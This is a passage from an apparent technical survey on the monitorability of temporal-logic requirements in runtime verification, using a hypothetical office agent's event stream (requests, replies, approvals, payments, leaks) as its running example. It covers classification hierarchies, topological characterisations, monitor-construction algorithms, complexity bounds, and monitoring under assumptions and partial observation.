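P and S have the same bad prefixes, so a monitor for P can report violations of the safety part of P, but never a violation that comes only from the liveness part. This does not determine whether P passes the classical test, because a monitor can also confirm that a requirement is satisfied. For example, R2 and R4 are both liveness properties, but R2 passes and R4 fails.

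### The safety–progress hierarchy

In 1990, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published a finer classification with six classes. In the table, α and β are conditions that an observer can check at each step from the events so far, such as "this event is a reply" or "no request is outstanding".

| Class | General form | Example for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G α | G¬e: no leak |
| Guarantee (co-safety) | F α | F s: the task is eventually closed |
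| Obligation | G α ∨ F β, or several of these joined by "and" | G¬e ∧ F s: R3 |
| Response | GF α | GF r: replies recur forever |
| Persistence | FG α | FG¬r: replies eventually stop |
| Reactivity | GF α ∨ FG β, or several of these joined by "and" | GF q → GF r: if requests recur forever, so do replies |

Safety and guarantee properties are also obligations, obligations are both response and persistence properties, and reactivity covers every property that LTL can express. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) use this hierarchy of classes to determine which properties a tool can verify or enforce at runtime.

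The general forms are useful because engineers often first write a requirement in a different form. R1 becomes a formula of the form G α if α is "any payment so far came after an approval". In *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) recall the theorem that every safety property expressible in LTL can be written as G α, and every such co-safety property as F α, where α refers only to the past.

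R4 is a response property because every request gets an answer exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which no request is outstanding. R6 adds the ban on leaks and is still a response property, where α is "no request is outstanding and no leak has occurred". R5 is also a response property, where α is "the first event was an approval, or this event is a reply".

### Safety, co-safety and obligation always pass

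Let u be a prefix that is neither good nor bad for a safety property. Since u is not good, some trace that continues u violates the property, and by the definition of safety, that trace has a bad prefix. This bad prefix must be longer than u, since otherwise u would extend it and would also be bad. So u has a bad extension and is not ugly. The same argument works for a co-safety property with good and bad exchanged.

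Obligations are Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties. Both kinds of property pass the classical test for monitorability, and negation, conjunction and disjunction preserve this, so every obligation passes too. For example, the obligation F s ∨ G¬e, "the task is eventually closed, or there is never a leak", is neither safety nor co-safety. Bollig uses a formula of this shape to show that some monitorable formulas are in neither class.

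The proof shows that a verdict remains possible, but outside LTL there may be no finite-state program that can reach it. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, call a property monitorable if it has a finite-state monitor that can reach a verdict from every state. The requirement "the run opens with one or more requests, then exactly as many replies, then an approval" is a co-safety property and has no ugly prefix, but it fails their definition because a finite-state monitor cannot count an unlimited number of requests. For LTL requirements the two definitions agree.

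### Beyond obligation, the class does not decide

R4 and R6 are both response properties, but only R6 passes. Among the persistence properties, "replies eventually stop" fails, while "replies eventually stop, or the task is closed at some point" passes, because the agent could always close its task next.

Amjad and colleagues' added-event construction makes any property pass the classical test. It also proves that some monitorable properties are not obligations. Given a property X that is not an obligation, such as GF r, the construction produces a version X′ that is satisfied whenever a new event c occurs.

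X′ is not an obligation. If it were, its conjunction with the safety property "c never occurs" would also be an obligation, but that conjunction is X, which is not one. X′ still passes because c is a *decisive event*, one that can settle the requirement at any point of the run.

A finite sequence of events can play the same role. Diekert and colleagues show that a property is monitorable if there is a finite sequence f such that either every trace containing f satisfies the property or every such trace violates it. The monitor only needs to detect f.

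They acknowledge that such a monitor may achieve little. Suppose a language is encoded in 7-bit ASCII, which includes 33 non-printable characters. A monitor that only waits for one of these characters to appear meets the definition, yet it misses some basic syntax errors. In another of their examples, a requirement fixes the first n + 2 letters of the run and forbids two b's in a row. A three-state monitor that checks only for two b's in a row meets their definition, although it misses runs that go wrong at the start. Such a monitor does not satisfy anticipation, which demands a verdict as soon as the prefix determines one.

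With this construction, the answer can also depend on the list of events, which is awkward in practice. Suppose an engineer writes R4 as an automaton over the agent's seven events, and the logging system later gains an eighth. The automaton has no transition for the new event, so it rejects every trace that contains it. R4 now passes the classical test, but only because the new event counts as a violation, even though the intended requirement on requests and replies has not changed. The formula G(q → F r) permits the new event and still fails the test.

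### The boundary of a property

Diekert and Leucker (2014), in *Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification*, characterised classical monitorability using topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with nearness. Their account needs only a way to measure the distance between two traces, and it explains why the hierarchy doesn't settle which requirements are monitorable.

Let the distance between two different traces be 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of events they share before they first differ. A trace that starts with q o p and one that starts with q o a share two events, so their distance is 1/4. The traces within some distance of a given trace form a *ball* around it, and every ball consists of all the infinite continuations of one prefix. A monitor that has read a prefix can determine only that the run lies in that prefix's ball, and each new event narrows this to a smaller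 ball.

A set is *open* if every member has a ball around it that lies entirely inside the set. For a property, this means that every satisfying trace has a good prefix, meaning one whose continuations all satisfy the property. The open sets are therefore the co-safety properties. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, so the closed sets are the safety properties.

The *boundary* of a set consists of the points around which every ball, however small, contains both members and non-members. On the number line, the boundary of the interval from 0 to 1 is its two endpoints. The boundary of the set of fractions is the whole line, because every stretch, however short, contains both fractions and numbers that are not fractions.

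A trace lies on the boundary of a property if each of its prefixes has some continuation that satisfies the property and some continuation that violates it. Boundary traces have no good or bad prefixes, so they are exactly the traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict.

If the boundary contains a ball, that ball consists of all the continuations of some prefix u. None of them ever gets a verdict, so u is ugly. Conversely, if u is ugly, its continuations form a ball that lies within the boundary. A property therefore passes the classical test exactly when its boundary contains no ball, which is usually stated as containing no non-empty open set.

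Every trace is on the boundary of R4, just as every real number is on the boundary of the fractions. The boundary of R6 consists of all the traces without a leak. There are infinitely many of these, but the set contains no ball, since every prefix has continuations with a leak. Topologists call such a set *nowhere dense*. One event is always enough to leave it, but its traces need not be rare in practice, since a well-behaved agent may produce one on every run.

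Diekert and colleagues describe a geometric counterpart to the decisive event. Every interval of the number line contains both fractions and other numbers, so the fractions fail the test there. If the line is drawn in a plane, however, the boundary of any set of points on the line lies within the line. The line contains no disc, so every such set passes the test. Adding an event to the alphabet is like adding the second dimension, because the old traces become a thin set among the new ones.

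Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The complexity of being monitorable*, show that every monitorable property is the union of an open set and a nowhere dense set. For R1, the open set contains the traces in which an approval comes before any payment, and the nowhere dense set contains the traces with neither event. For R6, the open set is empty. They also note that every subset of a nowhere dense set is monitorable, so monitorable sets can be arbitrarily complex. For example, an engineer could add to the ban on leaks a condition too complicated for any program to evaluate, and the resulting requirement would still be monitorable.

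No level of the hierarchy could mark the limit of monitorability, because the hierarchy ranks properties by how complicated they are to build from open sets, and complication confined to a thin set does not affect the classical test.

Diekert and Leucker also show that a property of infinite traces is monitorable if it can be expressed both as an infinite conjunction and as an infinite disjunction of monitorable requirements. They show that GF r, which is an infinite conjunction of monitorable requirements, cannot also be an infinite disjunction of them, a result that Diekert and colleagues cite.

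The definition allows observations other than prefixes of one run. Camerlo and Dagnino use open sets to model whatever a monitor can observe, and *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to observers who see several runs of a system.

### Which class gives which guarantee

The levels of guarantee that Aceto and colleagues set out correspond to positions of the boundary.

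| Guarantee | Properties that allow it | Where the boundary lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | some prefix is good or bad | does not cover all traces | R5 |
| Persistently informative | no prefix is ugly | contains no ball | R6 |
| Violation-complete | safety | entirely inside the property | R1 |
| Satisfaction-complete | co-safety | entirely outside the property | R2 |
| Complete | both safety and co-safety | empty | "the first event is an approval" |

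Violation-completeness is simply the definition of safety, and satisfaction-completeness is that of co-safety.

Runtime verification commonly focuses on safety properties, as Havelund and Peled (2023) note in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, so it usually guarantees violation-completeness.

### Havelund and Peled's six classes

In 2018 Klaus Havelund and Doron Peled proposed a classification that treats violation and satisfaction separately. A requirement is *always finitely refutable* if every violating trace has a bad prefix, *sometimes finitely refutable* if some violating traces have one and others do not, and *never finitely refutable* if none do. It is likewise *always*, *sometimes* or *never finitely satisfiable* depending on whether all, only some or none of its satisfying traces have a good prefix.

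Four of the six classes are familiar. "Always refutable" is safety, "always satisfiable" is co-safety, and "never refutable" is liveness. Havelund and Peled call "never satisfiable", the dual of liveness, *morbidity*. Adding the two "sometimes" classes makes the scheme cover every property.

Every requirement has one label for violation and one for satisfaction, so there are nine combinations. Each requirement falls into exactly one cell of the table, except for the trivial ones that every run meets or every run breaks. The table gives the result of the classical test for at least one example in each cell.

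| | Always satisfiable | Sometimes satisfiable | Never satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refutable | "the first event is an approval": passes | R1: passes | G¬e: passes |
| Sometimes refutable | q ∧ F s: passes | ¬e ∧ (F s ∨ GF r): passes; ¬e ∧ (a ∨ GF r): fails | R3 and R6: pass; a ∧ GF r: fails |
| Never refutable | R2: passes | G¬e ∨ F s: passes; R5: fails | R4: fails |

An operator can tell from the grid which verdicts to expect. A monitor will never report "satisfied" for R3 or "violated" for R5. The grid also shows the other levels of guarantee. Requirements in the top row are violation-complete, those in the left column are satisfaction-complete, and those in every cell except the bottom right one pass the weak test.

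The classical test does not match these classes. Amjad and colleagues note that several of them contain both requirements that pass and requirements that fail, and three cells in the table are mixed. A label such as "sometimes refutable" means that some violating traces have a bad prefix, but those traces may become unreachable later in the run. Compare R6 with a ∧ GF r, "the first event is an approval, and replies recur forever". Both are sometimes refutable and never satisfiable. A leak can violate R6 at any step, but only the first event can produce a verdict on a ∧ GF r. If that event is an approval, only GF r remains and the prefix is ugly.

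Havelund and Peled would monitor such requirements anyway, with a monitor that reports when a verdict has become impossible. They call a requirement "weakly monitorable" only if it fails the classical test but has at least one prefix that is not ugly. R1 is therefore not weakly monitorable by their definition, though it is by that of Amjad and colleagues. Later work, including *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* by Gorostiaga and Sánchez, has built on the classification.

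### From the formula to the answer

The shape of many formulas is enough to tell whether they are monitorable. In this table, x and y are different events from a set of at least three, and φ is any formula.

| Shape | Type | Classical test |
|---|---|---|
| G¬x | safety | passes |
| F x | co-safety | passes |
| ¬x W y | safety | passes |
| ¬x U y | co-safety | passes |
| G(x → X y) | safety | passes |
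| G¬x ∧ F y, G¬x ∨ F y | obligation | passes |
| GF x | response | fails |
| FG x | persistence | fails |
| G(x → F y) | response | fails |
| GF x → GF y | reactivity | fails |
| x ∨ GF y, x ∧ GF y | response | fails, but the first event may give a verdict |
| φ ∧ G¬x, φ ∨ F x | any | passes, perhaps only because of x |

Adding one operator can change the result. R5, "the first event is an approval, or replies recur forever", fails. Putting F in front of the a changes the requirement to "an approval comes at some point, or replies recur forever", which passes because an approval is a decisive event and can now arrive at any time.

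A requirement can be easier to monitor than its form suggests. For example, "at infinitely many steps, no leak has occurred so far" has the form GF α, like the requirements that are not monitorable. But once a leak has occurred, the condition is false at every later step, so the requirement is equivalent to G¬e ("no leak ever occurs"), which is monitorable. The general forms in the hierarchy therefore set only an upper limit on a requirement's complexity.

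Two non-monitorable requirements can also combine into a trivially monitorable one. No finite prefix can decide "replies recur forever", and none can decide "replies eventually stop". Every run satisfies one or the other, though, so joining them with "or" gives a requirement that is always true, and the monitor can output "satisfied" before the first event. Amjad and colleagues use this pair to show that a disjunction may have good prefixes that are good for neither of its parts.

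Redundant parts of a formula can delay a verdict without changing the formula's type. Brunello and colleagues give an example that, for the agent, becomes F(s ∧ (X q ∨ X¬q)), which says that the task is eventually closed and the next event either is or is not a request. The second half is always true, so the formula is equivalent to F s and the prefix s is good. But a tool that evaluates the longer formula literally on the events so far finds no next event after s, so it cannot yet confirm the formula. Brunello and colleagues report that deleting redundant parts does not solve this problem in general. They call a co-safety formula *intentionally cosafe* if every good prefix already contains all the information a literal evaluation needs. F s meets this definition, but the longer formula does not.

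## Deciding monitorability by algorithm

Longer formulas often match none of the common shapes. Bauer and colleagues published a procedure that applies the classical test to such formulas mechanically. It builds the monitor and then inspects it, so checking whether a requirement is monitorable also produces a working monitor.

### From a formula to a monitor

The procedure uses Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some of them accepting, connected by arrows that are labelled with events. A state may have several arrows for the same event, or none, so a trace can have many paths or none. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of these paths visits an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

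For a formula φ, the steps are:

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, and translate ¬φ into another.
2. In each automaton, delete every state from which no path visits accepting states infinitely often. A graph search finds these states in linear time.
3. Treat what remains as automata on finite words, with every state accepting. The automaton for φ now accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the one for ¬φ accepts it exactly when some continuation violates φ.
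4. Make both deterministic by the subset construction, in which each state of the new machine is the set of all states the old automaton could be in after the events so far.
5. Run the two new machines side by side. Output "violated" when the set for φ is empty, "satisfied" when the set for ¬φ is empty, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
6. Merge states whenever no later events could make their outputs differ. The result is the smallest possible monitor.
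7. Check that every reachable state has a path to a state with a conclusive output. If so, the requirement passes the classical test.

The two sets are never both empty, because every trace satisfies either φ or ¬φ. The procedure needs the second automaton because the first shows only whether a satisfying continuation exists, and a good prefix is one with no violating continuation. It builds the second automaton from ¬φ because negating a formula is easy, while complementing a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger.

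Leaving out step 2 can make a monitor miss violations. Take the formula G(¬e ∨ F false), adapted from an example by Bauer and colleagues. "F false" can never hold, so the formula only says that no leak ever occurs. A literal translation still produces a state that the automaton enters after a leak and can stay in forever, but from which it can never accept. Because of that state, the set for φ never becomes empty, and the monitor never reports the leak. Bauer and colleagues point out that some earlier monitor generators have this weakness. Those tools report a violation only when the text of the formula accounts for it, so they would never report a leak for this formula. If "F false" is replaced with "X false", they report the leak one event late.

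### R4, R5 and R6 as machines

R4 (every request is eventually answered) has an automaton with two states, "clear" and "waiting", of which "clear" is accepting. A request leads from "clear" to "waiting", a reply leads back, and all other events leave the state unchanged. The automaton for ¬R4 also has two states. Its start state loops on every event, but on a request the automaton can also move to an accepting state that loops on everything except a reply. An accepting run makes this move at a request that never gets a reply.

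Step 2 deletes nothing here. The set for R4 always contains "clear" or "waiting", and the set for ¬R4 always contains its start state, so neither is ever empty. Only two combinations of sets occur, both with the output "inconclusive", and step 6 merges them into one.

R6 adds the ban on leaks, and its automaton is the one for R4 without any arrows for e. A leak therefore empties the set for R6, and the monitor outputs "violated". The automaton for ¬R6 gains one accepting state, which a leak leads to and which loops on every event. Four combinations occur, two before a leak and two after. Each pair differs only in whether a request is outstanding, which does not affect any output, so step 6 merges each pair. The final monitor has two states, with e leading from "inconclusive" to "violated", and is the same as the monitor for "no leak" alone.

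The automaton for R5 (the first event is an approval, or replies recur forever) has four states: a start state, a state that accepts everything after an initial approval, and two states that record whether the latest event was a reply. The automaton for ¬R5 has three states, and its start state has no arrow for a. If the first event is an approval, the set for ¬R5 therefore becomes empty and the output becomes "satisfied". Any other first event leads to a group of four combinations in which neither set can ever become empty. Step 6 merges these four into one state with no arrows to other states.

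| | States for the formula | States for its negation | Combinations reached | Smallest monitor | States with no path to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| R6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The last column refers to the smallest monitor. A translation program may produce larger automata than these hand-built ones, but step 6 always ends with the same monitor.

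### Reading the answer, and misreading it

Step 7 is easiest to do by searching backwards from the conclusive states. Every prefix that leads to a state the search does not find is ugly. In the smallest monitor, all ugly prefixes lead to a single state, which appears in the monitors for R4 and R5 but not R6.

The weak test needs a smaller search, from the initial state to any conclusive state. A requirement fails only if its smallest monitor is a single state that outputs "inconclusive". *On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) describes such requirements as having "zero monitoring information". R4 fails the test and R5 passes.

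Searching only from the initial state is therefore not enough for the classical test. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) draws the monitor for a formula that, for the agent, means "the first event is an approval, and replies recur forever". The initial state has a path to "violated", but every prefix that begins with an approval is ugly.

Another error is to skip step 6 and then look for an inconclusive state whose arrows all lead back to itself. The unmerged machine for R4 has no such state, because it moves between two inconclusive states forever.

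The two verdicts also have to be examined together, as Havelund and Peled point out. Their algorithm marks the states from which "satisfied" is out of reach and those from which "violated" is out of reach, and only a state with both marks is ugly. An example is the requirement "either an approval comes before any payment and the task is closed at or after that point, or a payment comes before any approval and no leak follows". Once an approval has come first, the monitor can no longer output "violated", because the agent can always close its task later. Once a payment has come first, the monitor can no longer output "satisfied". Both marks therefore appear in the machine, but never on the same state, so the requirement passes.

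The algorithm can also give the wrong answer if it allows events that cannot happen. In the logic of Bauer and colleagues, any set of letters may be true at a step, whereas the office agent emits exactly one event per step. Consider the requirement "replies recur forever, or an approval and a payment happen in the same step". The agent can never satisfy the second half, so the requirement reduces to GF r, which is not monitorable. A tool that allows several letters at once reports it as monitorable, because a simultaneous approval and payment would always satisfy it. To get the right answer, an engineer must remove the arrows for impossible steps from both Büchi automata before step 2 of the algorithm. Adding "exactly one event per step" to the requirement as a conjunct is worse, because a step with two events would then count as a violation and every requirement would be reported as monitorable.

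### How large the monitor gets

The number of states in the Büchi automaton from step 1 may be exponential in the length of the formula. Step 4 may then produce 2ᵐ sets from an automaton with m states. The monitor's size can therefore be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Kupferman and Vardi showed that no construction can avoid this in the worst case. In their example, which Havelund and Peled explain, a run consists of blocks of n binary digits, and the last block, which follows a special marker, must repeat an earlier one. When the marker arrives, the monitor has to know which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks have occurred. The length of the formula grows only with the square of n, but for n = 5 the monitor must distinguish more than four billion sets of the 32 possible blocks.

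A running monitor can avoid the second increase by storing only the current sets and computing the next ones as each event arrives. Bauer and colleagues implemented their monitors partly this way. Detecting an ugly prefix is harder because it involves every possible future. Havelund and Peled calculate that detecting one during the run, without building the machine first, would take doubly exponential time per event. They recommend building the machine before monitoring starts.

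If the requirement is already a Büchi automaton with n states, Diekert and colleagues show that a monitorable one has a monitor with at most 2ⁿ states. Their proof uses a single subset construction, with no automaton for the complement, and tests whether the states in each set together accept no trace, which means "violated", or every trace, which means "satisfied". If the Büchi automaton is deterministic, with at most one arrow per event from each state, the monitor needs at most n + 1 states. The extra state is "violated", which the monitor enters when the automaton has no arrow for an event. Some monitors cannot be made smaller. For example, checking that a run opens with a particular sequence of k events requires k + 2 states, one for each number of events matched from 0 to k − 1 and two for the verdicts.

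Diekert and colleagues also prove that if a requirement has a monitor of their kind with n states, one fixed sequence of at most (n − 1)² events forces a verdict after any prefix. The construction starts with a short sequence that leads from one undecided state to a verdict. For each remaining undecided state, it follows the sequence built so far from that state and appends any events still needed to reach a verdict. For the conjunction of R1 and R2 (no payment before an approval, and the task is eventually closed), the sequence a s works after every prefix, although which verdict it forces depends on the prefix. Anyone can check a claim of monitorability by replaying such a sequence from every state of the monitor.

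### The 97 specification patterns

The collection of specifications behind the patterns experiment held 447 entries when Bauer and colleagues used it, of which 108 were labelled LTL. Eleven of those were incomplete or belonged to a different logic, which left 97 usable formulas. The 43 with a single-state monitor (44 by the paper's other count) make up about 44 per cent of these, and they fail both the classical and the weak test for monitorability.

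The 54 usable monitors did not show the double-exponential blow-up. Their state counts were in the same range as the lengths of their formulas, and every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata from which the tool had built it. Almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Bauer and colleagues attribute the small state counts to the particular formulas in the collection, but take them as evidence that the worst case does not matter much in practice, since the formulas came from real system designs. That seems fair for single requirements of this kind, but the experiment did not include long conjunctions of requirements, where the number of combinations can multiply.

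### How hard the decision is

Theorists measure the difficulty of such questions by the memory a program needs. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory and is known to contain strictly more problems. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

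| Input | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi automaton | Does it pass the classical test? | polynomial time |
| Büchi automaton | Does it pass the classical test? | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | Is it a safety property? | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | Is it a liveness property? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | Does it pass the classical test? | PSPACE-hard, solvable in EXPSPACE |

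For deterministic automata, Bauer's method checks whether every state has a path to either a dead end or a state that accepts everything. The automata above for R4, R5 and R6 are deterministic, so this check decides whether each is monitorable without automata for their negations. "Replies eventually stop" has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but its negation, GF r, does. An engineer can test GF r instead because a requirement and its negation have the same ugly prefixes.

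For general Büchi automata, polynomial memory is enough because a set of n states takes only n bits, and a program can go through the sets one at a time without storing the whole machine. Diekert and colleagues show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard by reduction from the PSPACE-complete problem of whether an automaton A on finite words accepts every word. They add a new event b and build a property that allows every continuation after the first b if A accepts the word before it, and otherwise requires b to recur forever. If A accepts every word, the first b always confirms the property, so the property is monitorable. If A rejects some word u, the prefix u b is ugly, so the property is not monitorable.

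The exact complexity of deciding monitorability for LTL formulas is unknown. Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton and applying the method above takes at most exponential memory. Bauer claimed in 2010 that polynomial memory is enough and that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm in his proof searches for a pair of states, one for φ and one for ¬φ, whose languages are both liveness properties. The proof relies on an earlier result that liveness of an LTL formula can be checked in PSPACE. Diekert and colleagues showed in 2015 that this result is wrong, because checking liveness is EXPSPACE-complete. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi proved the same independently. Bauer's theorem could still be true, but his proof does not establish it. Bauer had told Diekert and colleagues in 2012 that the published proofs about liveness were unconvincing.

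His argument for PSPACE-hardness also has a gap. He uses the formula G a ∨ GF(c ∧ φ), where c is a new letter, and assumes that it fails the test whenever φ can be satisfied. Let φ be r ∧ XG¬r, which means "this is the last reply". Some runs satisfy φ, but no run can satisfy it infinitely often, so the whole formula is equivalent to G a and passes. The hardness result still holds, but it needs a different proof. Let φ hold when the run opens with the correct record of a successful computation by a given program with polynomial memory, and consider φ ∧ GF c. If the program can succeed, then after the prefix containing that record only GF c remains to be satisfied, so the prefix is ugly. If the program cannot succeed, no run satisfies the formula, which passes trivially.

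Havelund and Peled (2023) state that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which would close the gap by raising the lower bound. Their proof depends on the claim that, for any satisfiable φ, F φ is monitorable exactly when φ has a good prefix. For a counterexample, let φ be "the current event is an approval and replies recur forever, or it is not an approval and replies eventually stop". No finite prefix can confirm φ, because it never settles whether replies recur forever. But F φ only requires φ to hold at some position. Replies either recur forever or eventually stop, so F φ is certain once a run has contained both an approval and an event that is not an approval. F φ is therefore monitorable, and the proof fails at this step. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still give the bounds of Diekert and colleagues.

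The liveness result does show that the weak test for LTL is EXPSPACE-complete. For any formula φ, let c be a proposition that does not occur in φ. The formula φ ∧ GF c has no good prefix, because c can stop holding after any prefix. It has the same bad prefixes as φ, because c can also hold infinitely often after any prefix. It therefore passes the weak test exactly when φ is not a liveness property, so the weak test is at least as hard as checking liveness. Exponential space is also enough, because a formula fails the weak test exactly when it and its negation are both liveness properties.

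Diekert and colleagues explain why their proof for liveness does not apply to the classical test. In the property they construct, the run first writes out a log of a computation, and if the log contains an error, the events that recur forever must indicate where it is. A faulty log is therefore an ugly prefix, because no finite observation can show which events will recur forever. Faulty logs can be written whether or not the computation succeeds, so the property fails the classical test in both cases and the result gives no information about the computation.

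They also suggest that deciding monitorability might be easier than building a monitor. For the requirement that a run start with a given sequence of k events, the monitor needs k + 2 states, but the boundary is empty, which is enough to show that the requirement is monitorable.

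## System knowledge and unreliable observation

All the tests so far assume that the system may produce any sequence of events and that the monitor sees every event exactly as it happened. Neither is realistic for the office agent. The engineer who deploys it knows something about how it works, and the monitor probably reads its events from a log or over a network, which can drop events or deliver them in the wrong order.

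### Counting only the runs the system can produce

Henzinger and Saraç's *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (2020) adapts the classical test to systems that the engineer partly understands. It represents this knowledge as an *assumption* A, the set of traces the system might produce. A prefix is good under A if all its continuations in A satisfy the requirement, and bad under A if they all violate it. The requirement is monitorable under A if every prefix the system can produce has a finite extension that the system can also produce and that is good or bad under A. The assumption may come from a model of the system, a fact about its environment (such as that a clock keeps ticking) or another monitor.

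R4 (every request is eventually answered) fails the classical test because a reply could always come later. But if the agent's mail component shuts down for good whenever a request has gone three events without a reply, then q o o o is bad, because no reply can follow. Any undecided prefix can be extended by q o o o, so R4 passes. Every violation now gets a verdict, because a request that is never answered must go three events without a reply, so R4 is a safety property under this assumption.

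R4 still fails if the engineer knows only the weaker fact that each reply comes within three events of some request. The run could then continue from q o o o with another request and a prompt reply, and that one reply would answer both requests.

Henzinger and Saraç's own example assumes that if a second request arrives before any reply to an earlier one, no reply ever comes again. (Their printed formula lacks a "next" operator and so forbids every reply after a request, which is stricter than they intend.) Two requests in a row then settle R4, which passes. But an agent that ignores a single request and then emits o forever violates R4 without getting a verdict, so this assumption provides a weaker guarantee than the shutdown.

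Knowledge of the system can also make a requirement unmonitorable. R6 (every request is eventually answered, and no leak) passes the classical test only because a leak is possible. If the agent cannot leak, R6 reduces to R4 and fails the test.

Extra knowledge about the system can make a requirement harder to monitor, but it never removes a verdict from a run that is still possible. If every continuation in A satisfies the requirement, so does every continuation in any subset of A. R6 becomes harder to monitor because the knowledge rules out exactly the runs that would have received a verdict.

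This cannot happen to safety, co-safety or obligation properties, which Henzinger and Saraç prove are monitorable under every assumption. R1, R2 and R3 therefore remain monitorable whatever the engineer learns about the agent. In the safety case, a run that violates the property has a bad prefix, and that prefix remains bad under any assumption that allows the run.

An assumption can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. For R1 (no payment before an approval), suppose the agent always pays its suppliers at some point after closing its task, and nobody can approve anything once the task is closed. If the task closes before any approval, the monitor can output "violated" immediately, possibly in time for someone to stop the payment.

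### Using an assumption safely

Henzinger and Saraç show that a requirement can pass under an assumption but fail when the assumption is instead added to it with "and", and vice versa. For example, if the engineer knows that replies recur forever, the event s settles the requirement "the task is eventually closed, and replies recur forever". Without that knowledge, the requirement fails because the part about replies remains undecided after s. Conversely, "replies recur forever, and no leak" passes the classical test, but "replies recur forever" fails under the assumption that the agent cannot leak.

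The engineer therefore builds the model into both Büchi automata before deleting any states, as when ruling out impossible steps. If both sets of states that the monitor tracks then become empty, the system has produced a run the model excludes, and the monitor can report a fourth output, "outside the model".

This output may come too late, because if a reply arrives after q o o o, the monitor has already output "violated" based on a false assumption. A verdict reached under an assumption is final only if the assumption is true. Some false assumptions can never be detected, because no finite prefix can refute an assumption such as "replies recur forever".

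An engineer may also be unsure which of two models is right. Suppose that after the task is closed, replies recur forever in one model and eventually stop in the other. The requirement "replies recur forever" is monitorable under each model, because closing the task settles it, but the verdicts are opposite. If either model might be right, closing the task no longer settles the requirement, and it is not monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç prove that this problem does not arise if the models are compatible, meaning that a prefix with a verdict under one model never has an extension with the opposite verdict under the other.

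They also prove that every requirement becomes monitorable under some assumption, but the assumption may be useless. One construction turns a requirement into a safety property by excluding every violating run that has no bad prefix. For R4 this excludes all violating runs, so the engineer would have to assume R4 to monitor it. A second construction, which aims only at monitorability, excludes every run for R4.

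Assumptions can also reduce the number of counters a monitor needs. For example, the requirement that at every point there have been no more payments than approvals and no more approvals than requests takes two counters to monitor, one for each comparison. If another monitor guarantees one of the comparisons, a single counter is enough. Henzinger and Saraç prove the general version, in which a requirement that needs k counters on its own can be monitored with k − ℓ under an assumption that itself takes ℓ counters to monitor.

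### Seeing only part of what happens

Bollig adds an observer who sees only part of each event. The observer *knows* that a requirement holds if every run of the system model that matches the observations so far satisfies it, and knows that it is violated if every such run violates it. A requirement is monitorable if the system can extend every observation sequence it can produce to a finite one after which the observer knows that the requirement holds or knows that it is violated. This is Henzinger and Saraç's definition if the observer sees everything, and the classical test if the system model also allows every possible run.

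When observation is unreliable, safety properties are no longer automatically monitorable. Suppose the log records a leak as ordinary activity, so that e looks like o, and the engineer has no model of the agent. Any o might have been a leak, but it is also possible that none were. The observer can therefore never know whether "no leak" holds, so this requirement, which is easy to monitor under full observation, becomes as hopeless to monitor as R4.

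A model can help here. Take a simplified agent that works for a while, emitting o. At any moment it may leak a secret, after which it keeps emitting o and may eventually close its task. If it finishes its work without leaking, it sends replies from then on. The observer can keep track of the states that the agent might be in:

| Observations | Possible states | What the observer knows about "no leak" |
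|---|---|---|
| none | working | nothing |
| o | working, leaked | nothing |
| o o | working, leaked | nothing |
| o o s | closed after a leak | violated |
| o o r | replying | satisfied |

In this model, only an agent that has leaked closes its task, so s shows that a leak has occurred, while a reply rules one out. Either s or a reply can follow from every undecided row, possibly after another o, so "no leak" is monitorable.

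Bollig's decision procedure constructs a deterministic machine that accepts when the observer knows the requirement holds, and another that accepts when the observer knows it is violated. A third machine recognises the observation sequences the system can produce. The procedure runs all three in parallel and checks whether every reachable combination of their states can lead to one in which the observer knows the answer. It always terminates, because a finite model has only finitely many sets of states the system could be in, though their number can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

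Bollig assumes that the observer notices every step, even if nothing about it is visible. If the log recorded ordinary activity as o and a leak as a blank line, the blank line would reveal the leak.

### Diagnosability

Research on industrial and other discrete-event systems uses a related notion, diagnosability. In Bollig's formulation, a fault is *diagnosable* if, whenever it occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has. In the example above, the agent may leak and then emit o forever, in which case the observer never learns of the leak. The leak is therefore not diagnosable, but "no leak" is still monitorable because monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible.

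Diagnosability is therefore the same as violation-completeness for the requirement "the fault never occurs", when the observer has a model and a partial view. It implies monitorability for the same reason safety does.

This definition sets no limit on the delay. Suppose the agent always closes its task eventually after a leak, but may emit any number of o events first. The leak is diagnosable, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that the observer will know. Bollig gives such a system and treats bounded delay as a stricter condition, under which the observer must know within D steps for some fixed D. If the agent always closed its task within five events of a leak, D = 5 would satisfy this condition. An operator who has to contain the damage needs the bounded version. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, by Cimatti, Grosen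 and colleagues, combines assumptions and partial observation for requirements that involve clock time.

### Channels that alter the record

So far, the observer has known exactly which information was missing, but communication channels are less predictable. Ferguson and colleagues note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order and that dropped telemetry from unmanned aircraft can cause spurious readings.

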